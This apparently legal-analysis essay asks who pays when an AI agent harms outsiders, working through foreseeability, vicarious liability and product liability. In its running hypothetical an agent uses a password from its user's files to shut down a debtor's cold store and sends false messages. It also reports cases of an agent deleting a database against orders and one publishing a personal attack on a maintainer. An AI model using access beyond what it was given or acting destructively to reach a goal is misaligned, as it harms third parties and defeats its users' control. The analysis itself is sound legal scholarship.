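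*The Wagon Mound* (1961) changed that rule. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators were not liable for the fire because a reasonable person would not have foreseen damage of that kind. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable, but the judges did not accept that this minor damage should make the operators liable for an unforeseeable fire. They thought it unjust for a slight lapse to bring unlimited liability. English courts have followed the decision since.

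A claimant does not have to show that the exact way the harm happened was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of children playing with unattended lamps.

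*Doughty v Turner* (1964) had the opposite outcome. A factory worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals at about 800 degrees Celsius. The splash hurt nobody. But a minute or two later the heat caused a reaction in the cover that nobody then knew was possible, and the liquid erupted over Doughty, who was standing nearby. His lawyers argued that he had suffered burns from hot liquid, which was the foreseeable danger of dropping something into the vat. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because it regarded the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

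American courts also tend not to excuse a defendant just because the harm came about in an unusual way. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, where hot liquid set a worker on fire. New York's highest court held that the contractor could be liable without having anticipated the precise manner of the accident.

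The victim may also be unexpected. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard helping a passenger onto a train dislodged a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. The dissenting judge would have treated her distance from the accident as a question of proximate cause. The case does not help Dana, because the customer was the person her agent was pursuing.

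### Three descriptions of the cold store

*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile. In each case, something hot and known to be dangerous burned someone in an unforeseeable way. The judges in *Hughes* described the harm by the injury, a burn, while those in *Doughty* described it by the mechanism, an eruption. If each court had used the other's approach, the boy in *Hughes* would probably have lost and Doughty would have won.

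The House of Lords faced the problem again in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat on its land. Two teenagers propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it thought the foreseeable danger was that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords, working from the same undisputed facts, described the danger as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and ruled in his favour.

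Dana's case can also be described at several levels of generality. The broadest description, that her agent damaged somebody else's property, is almost certainly too broad. Dana would be liable under it, because any user of an agent with access to email and files could foresee property damage in some form. But the *Wagon Mound*'s operators would also have lost under it, because fouled slipways and a burnt wharf are both property damage.

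Described at a middle level of generality, Dana's agent used a password it found in her files to enter a customer's account and disrupt his business. A wholesaler who considered why people lock passwords away would think of something like this, although she might picture a human thief rather than her own software. Dana is probably liable on this description too, but she could argue that people protect passwords for fear of leaked or deleted data, and that thawed stock is as different from that as the eruption was from the splash. The customer would reply that an intruder who can change a building's settings can obviously damage what is in it. In America a jury would normally decide between them, and in England a judge would.

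On the narrowest description, Dana's agent spoiled frozen goods through a building-control system to pressure a debtor. No reasonable wholesaler would have expected that, so if this description is the right one, Dana does not pay. But almost any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, and this description includes so much about how the harm happened that it seems inconsistent with *Hughes* and *Derdiarian*.

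Abungu expects lawyers to exploit this, with claimants describing the risk in general terms and defendants describing the particular chain of events. There is no agreed rule for choosing the level of description. The scope-of-risk test limits the choice somewhat, because it ties the description of the harm to the reason for calling the conduct careless. If the customer says Dana should have moved the passwords because somebody might use them to get into other people's systems, he is committed to a description at about the middle level. She cannot then add the frozen goods to make the harm look stranger, and he cannot broaden the description to cover every kind of damage. Some discretion remains, since a lawyer can also state the reason for the precaution broadly or narrowly, but the two sides then have to argue about something Dana could have considered before she started the agent.

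The type of loss may matter too. Abungu notes that English courts often apply tests that favour the claimant when the parties dispute whether a personal injury was foreseeable, and cites *Hughes* and *Jolley* as examples. Courts may not treat a wholesaler's customer with ruined stock as favourably.

### Whether unpredictability excuses the developer

The fear that unpredictable software would leave nobody liable predates today's agents. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) discusses a suggestion, reported by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, that courts might find a learning system's behaviour so unforeseeable that they would treat it as a superseding cause and relieve the developer of liability.

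Kowert rejects this view, arguing that most American courts now treat an intervening act as an ordinary question of foreseeability, and that a developer who could not predict exactly how its software would react is in much the same position as the contractor in *Derdiarian*. Juries can also divide fault by percentages, so a court no longer has to choose between making a slightly careless defendant pay for everything and letting it off completely. Kowert may be too confident that the old doctrine is fading, since the article cites a 1996 Supreme Court opinion according to which at least 44 of the 46 states that divided fault in this way still recognised superseding causes. But Kowert's central point, that a defendant needs to have foreseen the general danger but seldom the details, is sound.

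Abungu goes further and argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability at all, because they chose it. His argument depends on the engineering sense of "abstraction", which is easily mistaken for a lawyer's choice of how broadly to describe a harm. Engineers practise abstraction when they specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignore everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water and beans but not about where the beans come from. Abungu calls a developer's decisions about what to leave out "abstraction choices".

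Abungu applies the idea to agents in two ways. Developers could build systems from decision trees or explicit rules that people can inspect, but they prefer enormous neural networks because these perform better, even though they are opaque. Developers could also try to specify what the software should do in each situation, but they often use reinforcement learning instead, defining a reward and letting the model find its own ways to earn it. An agent's surprising conduct therefore results from decisions developers made for commercial and technical reasons, and Abungu thinks it would be unjust for the same firm to defend itself by saying it was surprised when the agent injures someone.

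Abungu concludes that the problem with negligence law lies almost entirely in duty. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and he finds that in some states, such as New York, they look closely at the facts of the particular injury. A developer can then have a claim dismissed before any jury hears it by showing that nobody could have predicted the specific failure. Abungu would have these judges treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent as foreseeable, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty but may refuse to recognise one for policy reasons, he would allow refusals only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. He sees no need for change in states such as Oregon, which he describes as effectively presuming foreseeability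 at this stage.

He would leave breach and proximate cause as they are. Juries usually decide both on the detailed facts, and he sees no sign that they systematically disadvantage claimants. Deciding them this way also protects developers, who can still show that they designed and tested the agent with reasonable care or that the particular injury was not a foreseeable result of their conduct. In one of his examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies. Under his proposal, the family would not have to prove at the outset that anyone could have predicted that scheduling error, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

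The weakest step in Abungu's argument is the claim that developers could have chosen otherwise. No decision tree can read a customer's emails and work out how to get an invoice paid, so the realistic alternative to an unpredictable agent is often no agent. Abungu partly concedes this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. His argument is still a good reason not to let developers use their product's unpredictability as an excuse, but it gives less support to the idea that building the product was careless.

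Abungu limits the proposal to personal injuries and to claims against developers, and Dana's case involves neither. His reasoning also doesn't apply easily to her, because she didn't design the model and could not have made it more predictable. She did choose to state a goal and leave out the steps to save time, and one could argue that she should not complain that she didn't know what the steps would be. But duty was never her best defence, and Abungu's approach would not change her position on breach and proximate cause, where a jury would still decide which description of the cold store to accept.

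### What a $50 review is worth

Whether Dana was careless depends on what precautions she should have taken. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

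Suppose Dana could have paid someone $50 to review the agent's plan before it acted, and the review would have caught the shutdown. If the chance of losing the $80,000 of stock was 1 per cent, the expected loss was $800, so she should have paid for the review. If the chance was 0.01 per cent, the expected loss was only $8, so she was entitled to skip it. The expected loss equals the price of the review when the chance is 1 in 1,600.

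Reviews are worth less if reviewers miss things. In the Anthropic test, only 13.6 per cent of participants stopped a plainly dangerous command. If Dana's reviewer did no better, a review would reduce an expected loss of $800 by only about $109. The review would still be worth its $50 cost, but not if the chance of the loss fell below about 1 in 220. Moving the password folder is much more worthwhile because Dana need do it only once. If she uses the agent for 200 invoices a year, even a 0.01 per cent chance of the loss each time adds up to an expected loss of $1,600 a year. A court could therefore excuse her for skipping the reviews and still find her careless for not moving the folder.

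The calculation also changes when it includes other harms. Suppose the chance of losing the stock is 0.01 per cent, but there is also a 5 per cent chance that the agent will do $1,000 of damage to a customer's records. The expected losses are $8 and $50. Together they justify a $50 review, which the risk to the stock alone would not. If Dana skips the review and the stock is lost, must she pay for it?

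Kowert describes two approaches. Under the older one, the risk of the harm that happened must have been enough by itself to make the conduct careless, so Dana does not pay for the stock. Under the one Kowert considers the modern trend, the harm need only be among the risks that made the conduct careless, so she probably does. Judge Henry Friendly defended a similar result in *In re Kinsman Transit* (1964). He argued that when conduct carries a large risk of small damage and a small risk of much greater damage of the same general sort, the improbability of the greater damage is no reason to excuse the defendant from paying for it. His reasoning applies to Dana only if damaged records and spoiled stock are the same general sort of harm, which again depends on how the harms are described.

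In practice nobody can give the probability to two decimal places. Section 3 of the Restatement states the formula in words and refers to the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, meaning the likelihood a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. That estimate depends on evidence of what agents do unasked, which a busy wholesaler may never have read. Not having read it does not always help her, since Zipursky notes that reasonable care can include finding out how likely an injury is. Hindsight may also hurt her. Kowert warns that after an accident with software, an expert can almost always identify some cheap change that would have prevented it, and a jury would see that moving a folder is very easy.

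Zipursky doubts that the formula captures what negligence means. Jurors are supposed to decide what an ordinarily prudent person would have done, and people are usually negligent because they aren't paying attention, rather than because they miscalculate. Dana, for example, never weighed the cost of a review because it did not occur to her to have one. The formula is more useful for deciding afterwards whether she should have thought of it.

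### Losses without carelessness

Suppose neither Dana nor the developer had been careless. Dana locked away her passwords, chose a product with a good record and had somebody check the agent's plan, and the developer tested the product thoroughly. The agent still got into the building controls, and the stock spoiled. On the negligence view, the customer recovers nothing from Dana or the developer, although he had no part in the decision to use an agent and received none of the benefit.

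Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that no precaution can eliminate all the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure, and proposes strict liability under the rules for exceptionally dangerous activities. The magazine Noema published a related complaint about developers, who are liable only if they failed to adopt a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the harm. Because the technology is so new, few precautions are well established.

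The gap matters more because victims have little else to rely on. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the main near-term routes to redress because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In earlier work, which Abungu cites, he suggested that courts could do part of this within negligence by finding proximate cause whenever a developer could have anticipated the general risk. That would help victims whose claims fail because the accident was strange, but not those whose claims fail because nobody was careless.

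Defenders of negligence can reply that the law has always left some victims without compensation. The pedestrian killed by the bolting horse in *Hammack v White* was as blameless as Dana's customer, and his family recovered nothing. A business with a cold store can also protect itself by insuring its stock and changing its old passwords.

Defenders of this view have a better reply, that unpredictability raises the standard of care. If people know that agents sometimes take bizarre steps, a reasonable user will limit their access, and a user who gives them a great deal of access is careless even if she could not have guessed what they would do. On this argument, many losses that look like pure bad luck result from carelessness about access. This answers the objection in Dana's actual case, where the agent had access to the password file, but not in the version where Dana was careful. The more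 damage agents do even when users are careful, the harder it is to defend leaving strangers to bear those losses.

Even so, this does not mean that the careful Dana should pay. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users should bear all these risks when some are individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise. A wholesaler who has taken every reasonable precaution can do little else to reduce the risk except use the agent less, while the firm that built it may be able to do more. But employers have long had to pay for employees' wrongs that they could not have prevented by being careful, and the customer may wonder why Dana should be better off for using software instead of a clerk.

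## The view that the agent should be treated like an employee

Some lawyers would remove that advantage by treating the agent as the law treats an employee. Dana would then be liable for any wrong the agent committed in the course of its work, however careful she had been. This rule, called vicarious liability, has applied to employers for more than three hundred years.

The usual reasons for holding employers liable for their employees' wrongs apply fairly well to AI agents. An employer sends somebody to deal with strangers, keeps the profit and cannot watch every step, and the same is true of an agent's user. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people should not owe less care because they use an AI agent instead of a person. The rule also affects how much people delegate. Under negligence law, a careful user pays nothing,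 however many agents she runs. If she had to pay for every wrong her agents committed, as an employer does, she would have to consider whether an errand was worth the risk.

The customer would also have less to prove. He would have to show that the agent did something wrongful on the job, as he would with a clerk, but not that Dana's own conduct was a proximate cause of his loss.

The customer would not always win. Suppose the agent had truthfully reported his overdue invoice to a credit-rating company, and he had lost a loan as a result. A clerk who did that would probably have done nothing wrong, so Dana would owe nothing.

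### What counts as the agent's work

Most disputes under this rule would be about whether the harmful act was part of the job. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a man crossing a London street and broke his leg. The cart's owner said he had no business in that part of town and his men must have gone there for their own purposes. The judge told the jury that the owner was liable if his men had gone out of their way while on his business, even to call on a friend, but not if the driver was on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man. Lawyers call a minor departure from the job a detour and a complete one a frolic.

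Both of the agent's acts look like detours, because it wrote to the customer's clients and switched off the cold store to get the invoice paid, not for a purpose of its own. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer would never go on a frolic except in science fiction. Kolt points out that such remarks are decades old, and finds limited but growing evidence that agents pursue ends of their own. If Dana's agent had abandoned the invoice to copy itself onto the customer's server, she could plausibly call that a frolic.

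The widest test comes from *Ira S. Bushey v. United States* (1968). A drunken Coast Guard seaman returned at night to his ship, which was in a floating drydock for repairs, and turned some wheels on the dock's wall for no apparent reason. This let water into the dock's tanks, and the ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. The seaman was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Friendly held the government liable because a business cannot justly disown "accidents which may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities". This accident met that test because sailors go ashore, drink and come back across the dock. The government would not have been liable if he had caused an accident in the street on his way back.

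The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach to much graver wrongs, as Huberman recounts in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. In *Bazley v Curry* (1999), the court held a children's home liable for sexual abuse by an employee whose job gave him a parent's private access to the children. In a companion case, it did not hold a recreational club liable for abuse by its programme director, because his job involved only group activities in public. The work must significantly increase the risk of the wrong, not merely provide an opportunity for it. But the employer need not have been careless in creating that risk, and the wrong need not be foreseeable in the sense that negligence law requires.

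False and bullying messages are a characteristic risk of leaving debt collection to an unsupervised agent, so Dana would be liable for the report of insolvency. The cold store is a harder case because the answer depends on how we describe the activity. Breaking into refrigeration controls is not a characteristic risk of debt collection, but misusing a password may well be a characteristic risk of giving an agent a deadline and access to somebody's files. The second description seems fairer, because Dana exposed the customer to that agent and not to debt collection in general. Still, we have to decide how broadly to describe the activity, which raises the same difficulty as deciding how broadly to describe a harm.

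Most American courts use a narrower test than the one in *Bushey*. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) treats an employee's act as outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of his employer. The sailor's act would have been outside the scope of his employment under this test. Both harms caused by Dana's agent would be within the scope if a court were willing to infer from the agent's logs that it intended to serve Dana's purposes.

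The UK Supreme Court also gave weight to purpose in *WM Morrison v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the Morrisons supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. When his managers asked him to send payroll data to the company's outside auditors, he kept a copy and later put the personal details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. More than 9,000 of them sued the company and won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that an employer is liable only if the wrong is so closely connected with the employee's authorised work that it can fairly be regarded as done in the ordinary course of employment. Skelton's disclosure failed that test because he was pursuing a vendetta against Morrisons, and his work had given him little more than the opportunity to do it.

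Dana cannot use the argument that succeeded for Morrisons, because her agent had no grudge against her. Under the English test she would be liable for the false message, since she had authorised the agent to write emails about the invoice and it wrote a dishonest one. She has a better argument about the cold store, because she had authorised nothing like operating somebody else's machinery and could say that the password only gave the agent an opportunity. The customer would answer that Skelton was working against his employer, while the agent was working for Dana. That answer would probably succeed, but an English judge could reasonably decide in Dana's favour.

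### An order never to contact third parties

Suppose Dana had added "never contact third parties" to her instruction, and the agent had written to the customer's clients anyway. She would naturally think the prohibition put the message outside the agent's job.

The London General Omnibus Company made the same argument in *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862). It had given its drivers printed cards forbidding them to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival's bus and damaged it. All but one of the appeal judges upheld the verdict against the company. They reasoned that a jury could find that the driver was trying to promote his employer's business, and that if he was, the company was liable despite the card. One of them said the law was "not so futile" as to let an employer escape liability by giving his staff secret instructions.

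An employer can, however, limit the job itself. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor injured a colleague while moving a bus that was in his way. His employer had forbidden conductors to drive, and it was not liable because driving was not part of a conductor's job. Dana's order is more like the one on the omnibus company's card. She wanted the agent to collect a debt by writing to people, and she restricted only whom it could write to. The message would have fallen outside the job if she had given the agent a narrower one, such as drafting reminders for her to send herself.

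The order would not help her with the cold store either. The building-control account belonged to the customer, who is not a third party to his own debt, so an agent could have followed her order exactly and still spoiled the stock.

The order would also help Dana in a negligence claim, as evidence that she had taken some care, although agents do not always obey such orders, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database showed. A setting that blocked email to unlisted addresses would be much better evidence. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intended a message she had forbidden. The order would also matter if a court applied the ordinary rule for representatives instead of the stricter one for employees. Kolt explains that section 7.04 of the agency Restatement makes a person liable for her representative's wrongs if they were within the representative's actual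 authority or she later ratified them. Dana did not authorise the message, so the customer's claim would fail under that section unless Dana had read the message afterwards and approved it.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

In all of these cases a person had committed a wrong for which the employer was liable. An AI agent owes nobody a duty, so it cannot commit a tort. The agency Restatement also excludes software from its definition of a representative. A comment there, which Kolt quotes, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", although it limits this to the present. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) advises that general agency principles favour the same result as California's bar on the autonomy defence. They may do so as a matter of policy, but a court that followed the Restatement would not reach the question of whether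 the AI agent was on a frolic.

English law presents the same obstacle. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's exception for unforeseeable kinds of act applies to negligence. An employer cannot avoid vicarious liability for a wrong its clerk committed on the job by proving that nobody could have foreseen it. Ordinary vicarious liability can still apply when a firm uses the software through a human employee. If one of Dana's salespeople had carelessly given the agent the password file, her company would be liable for that carelessness, and the customer would not need a new rule about agents.

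Huberman proposes a new legal category for machines that can make somebody else liable without being persons. A court would compare the machine's outward behaviour with that of a reasonable person. If a self-driving car missed a stop sign that a reasonable driver would have seen, it drove negligently, and nobody would have to search its software for a defect. Huberman admits that calling the machine's behaviour an "act" is a legal fiction, but considers it tolerable because tort law usually judges what people do and not what they were thinking. The theory concerns physical machines such as cars and surgical robots, but it applies easily to Dana's case, because a reasonable debt collector would not thaw a debtor's stock.

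The agent must also have been doing its job, which for Huberman means that the harm came from a characteristic risk of using the machine for its task, as in *Bushey*, even if nobody authorised the act. The owner of a self-driving car might therefore be liable for its driving errors, but not if the car started its own engine in a garage to recharge its battery and the exhaust fumes killed someone.

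Several writers object that software lacks much of what makes somebody a representative. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that American law imposes on representatives, and the threat of liability does not deter them. Kolt also doubts that the rewards, monitoring and penalties usually used to control representatives will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. These objections give Dana good reason to be wary of delegating, but they are weaker reasons for refusing the customer's claim, since the duties exist to protect Dana, and an employer is liable for a disobedient clerk as well as an obedient one.

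*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, argues that existing law can already attribute an agent's conduct to people without making the agent a legal person. It treats intention in law as a device for allocating responsibility. Courts infer intention from behaviour and impute it to companies, which have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that programs make without human review. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm summary, lists the five factors that Gervais and Nay would use to decide when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design invites reliance, how opaque it is, and the setting in which it operates. The summary adds that these factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test.

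The precedents support this view less than Gervais and Nay suggest. Courts attribute to a company what its human staff know, and they hold an employer vicariously liable for a wrong by a human employee. Neither practice shows that an act by software alone can count as the wrong. A court could extend the rule to cover such acts, and there are decent reasons to do so, but it would be making new law.

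Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a working server with a login system, and in 50 trials they obstructed it with missing components, permission errors, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. The agent seldom just repeated a failed command, and it often changed its method. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often when all four obstacles were present, apparently because it then abandoned the failing tools and built something new. If agents generally behave like this, frolics will be rare and detours common, because an obstructed agent will look for unexpected ways of doing what its user wanted. But 50 trials of one programming task cannot establish that, and none of the obstacles involved someone else's property.

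### A clerk or a contractor

A court that compared the agent to a human worker might still choose a kind of worker that doesn't suit the customer's purposes. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a builder or a debt-collection firm, is not usually liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao argues in *Acting with AI* that a user who states only a goal is in the same position, because she decides what the agent should achieve but not how.

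The comparison is part of a scheme with three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies if the tool is defective. In collaborative planning, either the person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao treats drift as a frolic, so the user is not vicariously liable and the claim is against the developer for defective design.

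To classify a harmful step, a court would search the agent's logs for a goal set by a person and a chain of steps leading from that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders without asking first. An unauthorised step towards the user's goal still counts as collaborative planning. Dana's logs connect the shutdown to the invoice, so under Yao's scheme she is like a contractor's customer, and liability should fall mainly on whoever built or supplied an agent with so few restraints.

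The false message might count as drift. Yao gives an example from February 2026, when a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to write and publish, and reportedly did not read the post first. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it responded to a rejection with an attack, and that the operator's liability depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave it and whether the operator ignored warning signs. This is close to asking whether the operator was careless, so in practice Yao's approach often puts users under the negligence rule.

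The contractor comparison relies too heavily on who chose the method. Huberman lists other factors that Canadian courts consider, including whether the worker brings his own equipment, hires his own helpers, takes a financial risk and can make a profit. Courts use these to decide whether he is in business on his own account. Dana's agent used her email, files and password, and it could neither gain nor lose money, so it looks much more like a clerk than a contractor. She could also have controlled its methods by requiring it to ask before each step, and courts usually give weight to an employer's right of control even if the employer doesn't use it.

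Comparing the agent to a contractor would also reward users for supervising less. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A victim can at least sue a real contractor. The comparison would be fair to Dana's customer only if the developer took the contractor's place, as Yao intends.

### Users who are not businesses

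Part of the case for employers' liability is that a business can insure against its employees' wrongs and recover the cost through its prices. Dana's company can do that, but a man who asks an agent to rebook his holiday cannot pass the cost on to anyone, and he may not realise that he has taken on anything like an employee. Huberman notes that the judges in *Bazley* warned against turning employers into "involuntary insurers" for wrongs unconnected with the risks of their business, and many consumers would feel that the term described them.

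But employers' liability has never applied only to businesses. A family that employs a nanny or a driver can be vicariously liable for what that employee does at work, even though the family has no customers to share the cost. Household insurance could cover agents if claims became common. Until it does, a legislature that adopted the employee rule would have good reason to begin with people who use agents in a trade, such as Dana.

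Desai (2026) doubts that rules made for humans are the right starting point. Software engineers already divide systems so that one program needs another's permission to gain access, and Desai considers these controls arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human representative. Such controls might well have kept Dana's agent out of the cold store. But somebody still has to bear the loss when the controls fail or nobody turns them on.

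Even if the agent is like an employee, its employer need not be the user. *AI Agents are not ready* says that model trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, whereas agency law assumes one representative taking orders from one person. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, thinks these hidden principals undermine the purposes of agency law, but would adapt the law to them rather than abandon it. Huberman leaves open whether the user or the distributor should count as the employer. An agent pursues the user's goals, which is a reason to choose the user, but its designers built in the ways it pursues them.

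Courts have dealt with a similar problem when one firm lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority in Liverpool hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships. The driver carelessly injured a man. The firm had told him which cargo to move, and its contract with the authority even described him as the firm's employee, but the firm had no power to tell him how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. English courts have since accepted that two employers can sometimes be liable for the same worker, so the customer might be able to sue both Dana and the developer. If he had to choose, Dana could argue that she had only told the agent which debt to collect, and that the developer had trained it how to do the work.

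## The view that the maker should answer instead of the user

Dana could take the crane case further and say that she should not pay at all. She typed one sentence, but the developer's training had already made the agent persistent when a customer ignores an email and left it willing to use a password nobody had given it for that purpose. Dana could not inspect or change those traits. If whoever shaped the harmful behaviour is liable, the developer should pay for the spoiled stock and the customer should have no claim against Dana.

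The developer is also far better placed to find the problem. Suppose again that the agent has a 0.01 per cent chance of ruining a customer's stock each time it chases an invoice. A developer that runs the task 30,000 times in a realistic simulation has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. Dana, with 200 invoices a year, would need 150 years to collect as much evidence. The developer can also justify spending more on a remedy, such as a change in training that no single user could make or pay for. If its agents chase a million invoices a year, they will destroy about $8 million of stock, so a change that halves the damage is worth up to $4 million.

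Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. He wrote that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if they had been careful, because they can anticipate some hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost among their buyers. In the invoice example, that cost would add $8 to the price of each job. No other justice joined his opinion, but the court adopted strict product liability in 1963 and most other states followed.

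Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, names Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who want developers to pay when their products prove unsafe. Stanciuc quotes Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". How far existing law makes developers liable depends on the kind of claim the customer brings.

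### Defective designs and missing warnings

American product liability law gives the customer two main grounds for suing the developer. As Shrestha explains in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about dangers it knew of or should have foreseen. The customer didn't buy the agent, but American courts generally let bystanders sue.

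He would first have to persuade the court that software is a product, a question American courts have not settled. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over the suicide of a minor who had used a chatbot. The court let the claim proceed and accepted that the app could be a product, because the complaint was about the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

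The customer would then have to propose a safer design. An obvious one is an agent that stops and asks before it uses a password to enter an account that does not belong to its user. The developer could answer that people soon tire of approving requests. That is a good objection to prompts at every step, but an agent that collects debts should hardly ever need to enter a stranger's account, so this restriction would prompt few requests. The customer would also have to show that the restriction would have worked, which is easier if the surrounding software enforces it than if the developer merely trains the model to follow it.

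Because this test depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, it is close to a test of whether the developer was careless. California offers claimants an easier test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Putting this burden on the developer matters because it holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and tested its agent.

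A claim about warnings is weaker here. The developer could have prominently warned Dana that the agent may use any password it can read, but the customer would have to show that Dana would then have moved the folder. If the developer did warn her and she ignored it, the warning becomes evidence against her. Under the Restatement on product liability, a manufacturer cannot substitute a warning for a reasonably safe design, so developers at least cannot shift every risk to users in the small print.

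Shrestha thinks these rules suit software that carries out programmed tasks but not software that acts on its own judgment. For the latter, a court would first check that the harm came from the software's judgment rather than from the manufacturer's design or a user's modification. It would then weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision. The first step is hard to apply to Dana's agent, because its willingness to use the password was in one sense its own judgment but came from the developer's training. A developer could use the distinction to deny responsibility for behaviour that its own methods produced.

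### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to claimants. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, note that the directive expressly counts software as a product and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care.

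A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A developer is therefore unlikely to succeed with the defence that it did not expect its agent's behaviour.

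The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier through what Freshfields describes as rebuttable presumptions, which are conclusions a court draws unless the defendant disproves them. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely.

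The developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may withdraw this defence. After incidents like the one at PocketOS, the defence would not cover an agent's readiness to use stray passwords.

Even so, the directive would not help Dana's customer. It compensates only human beings, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If an agent switched off a neighbour's home freezer, the neighbour could claim for the food, but a company that lost $80,000 of trade stock would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault. The directive also leaves fault-based claims against users in place.

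Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the directive's predecessor and also excludes business property. It is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. The law firm Freshfields quotes the Law Commission's view that the regime "has not kept pace" with products over the past 40 years, particularly digital ones. CMS, another law firm, expects the Law Commission's review to study the new directive closely and says the directive will seemingly apply in Northern Ireland.

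### Harm without a wrongdoer

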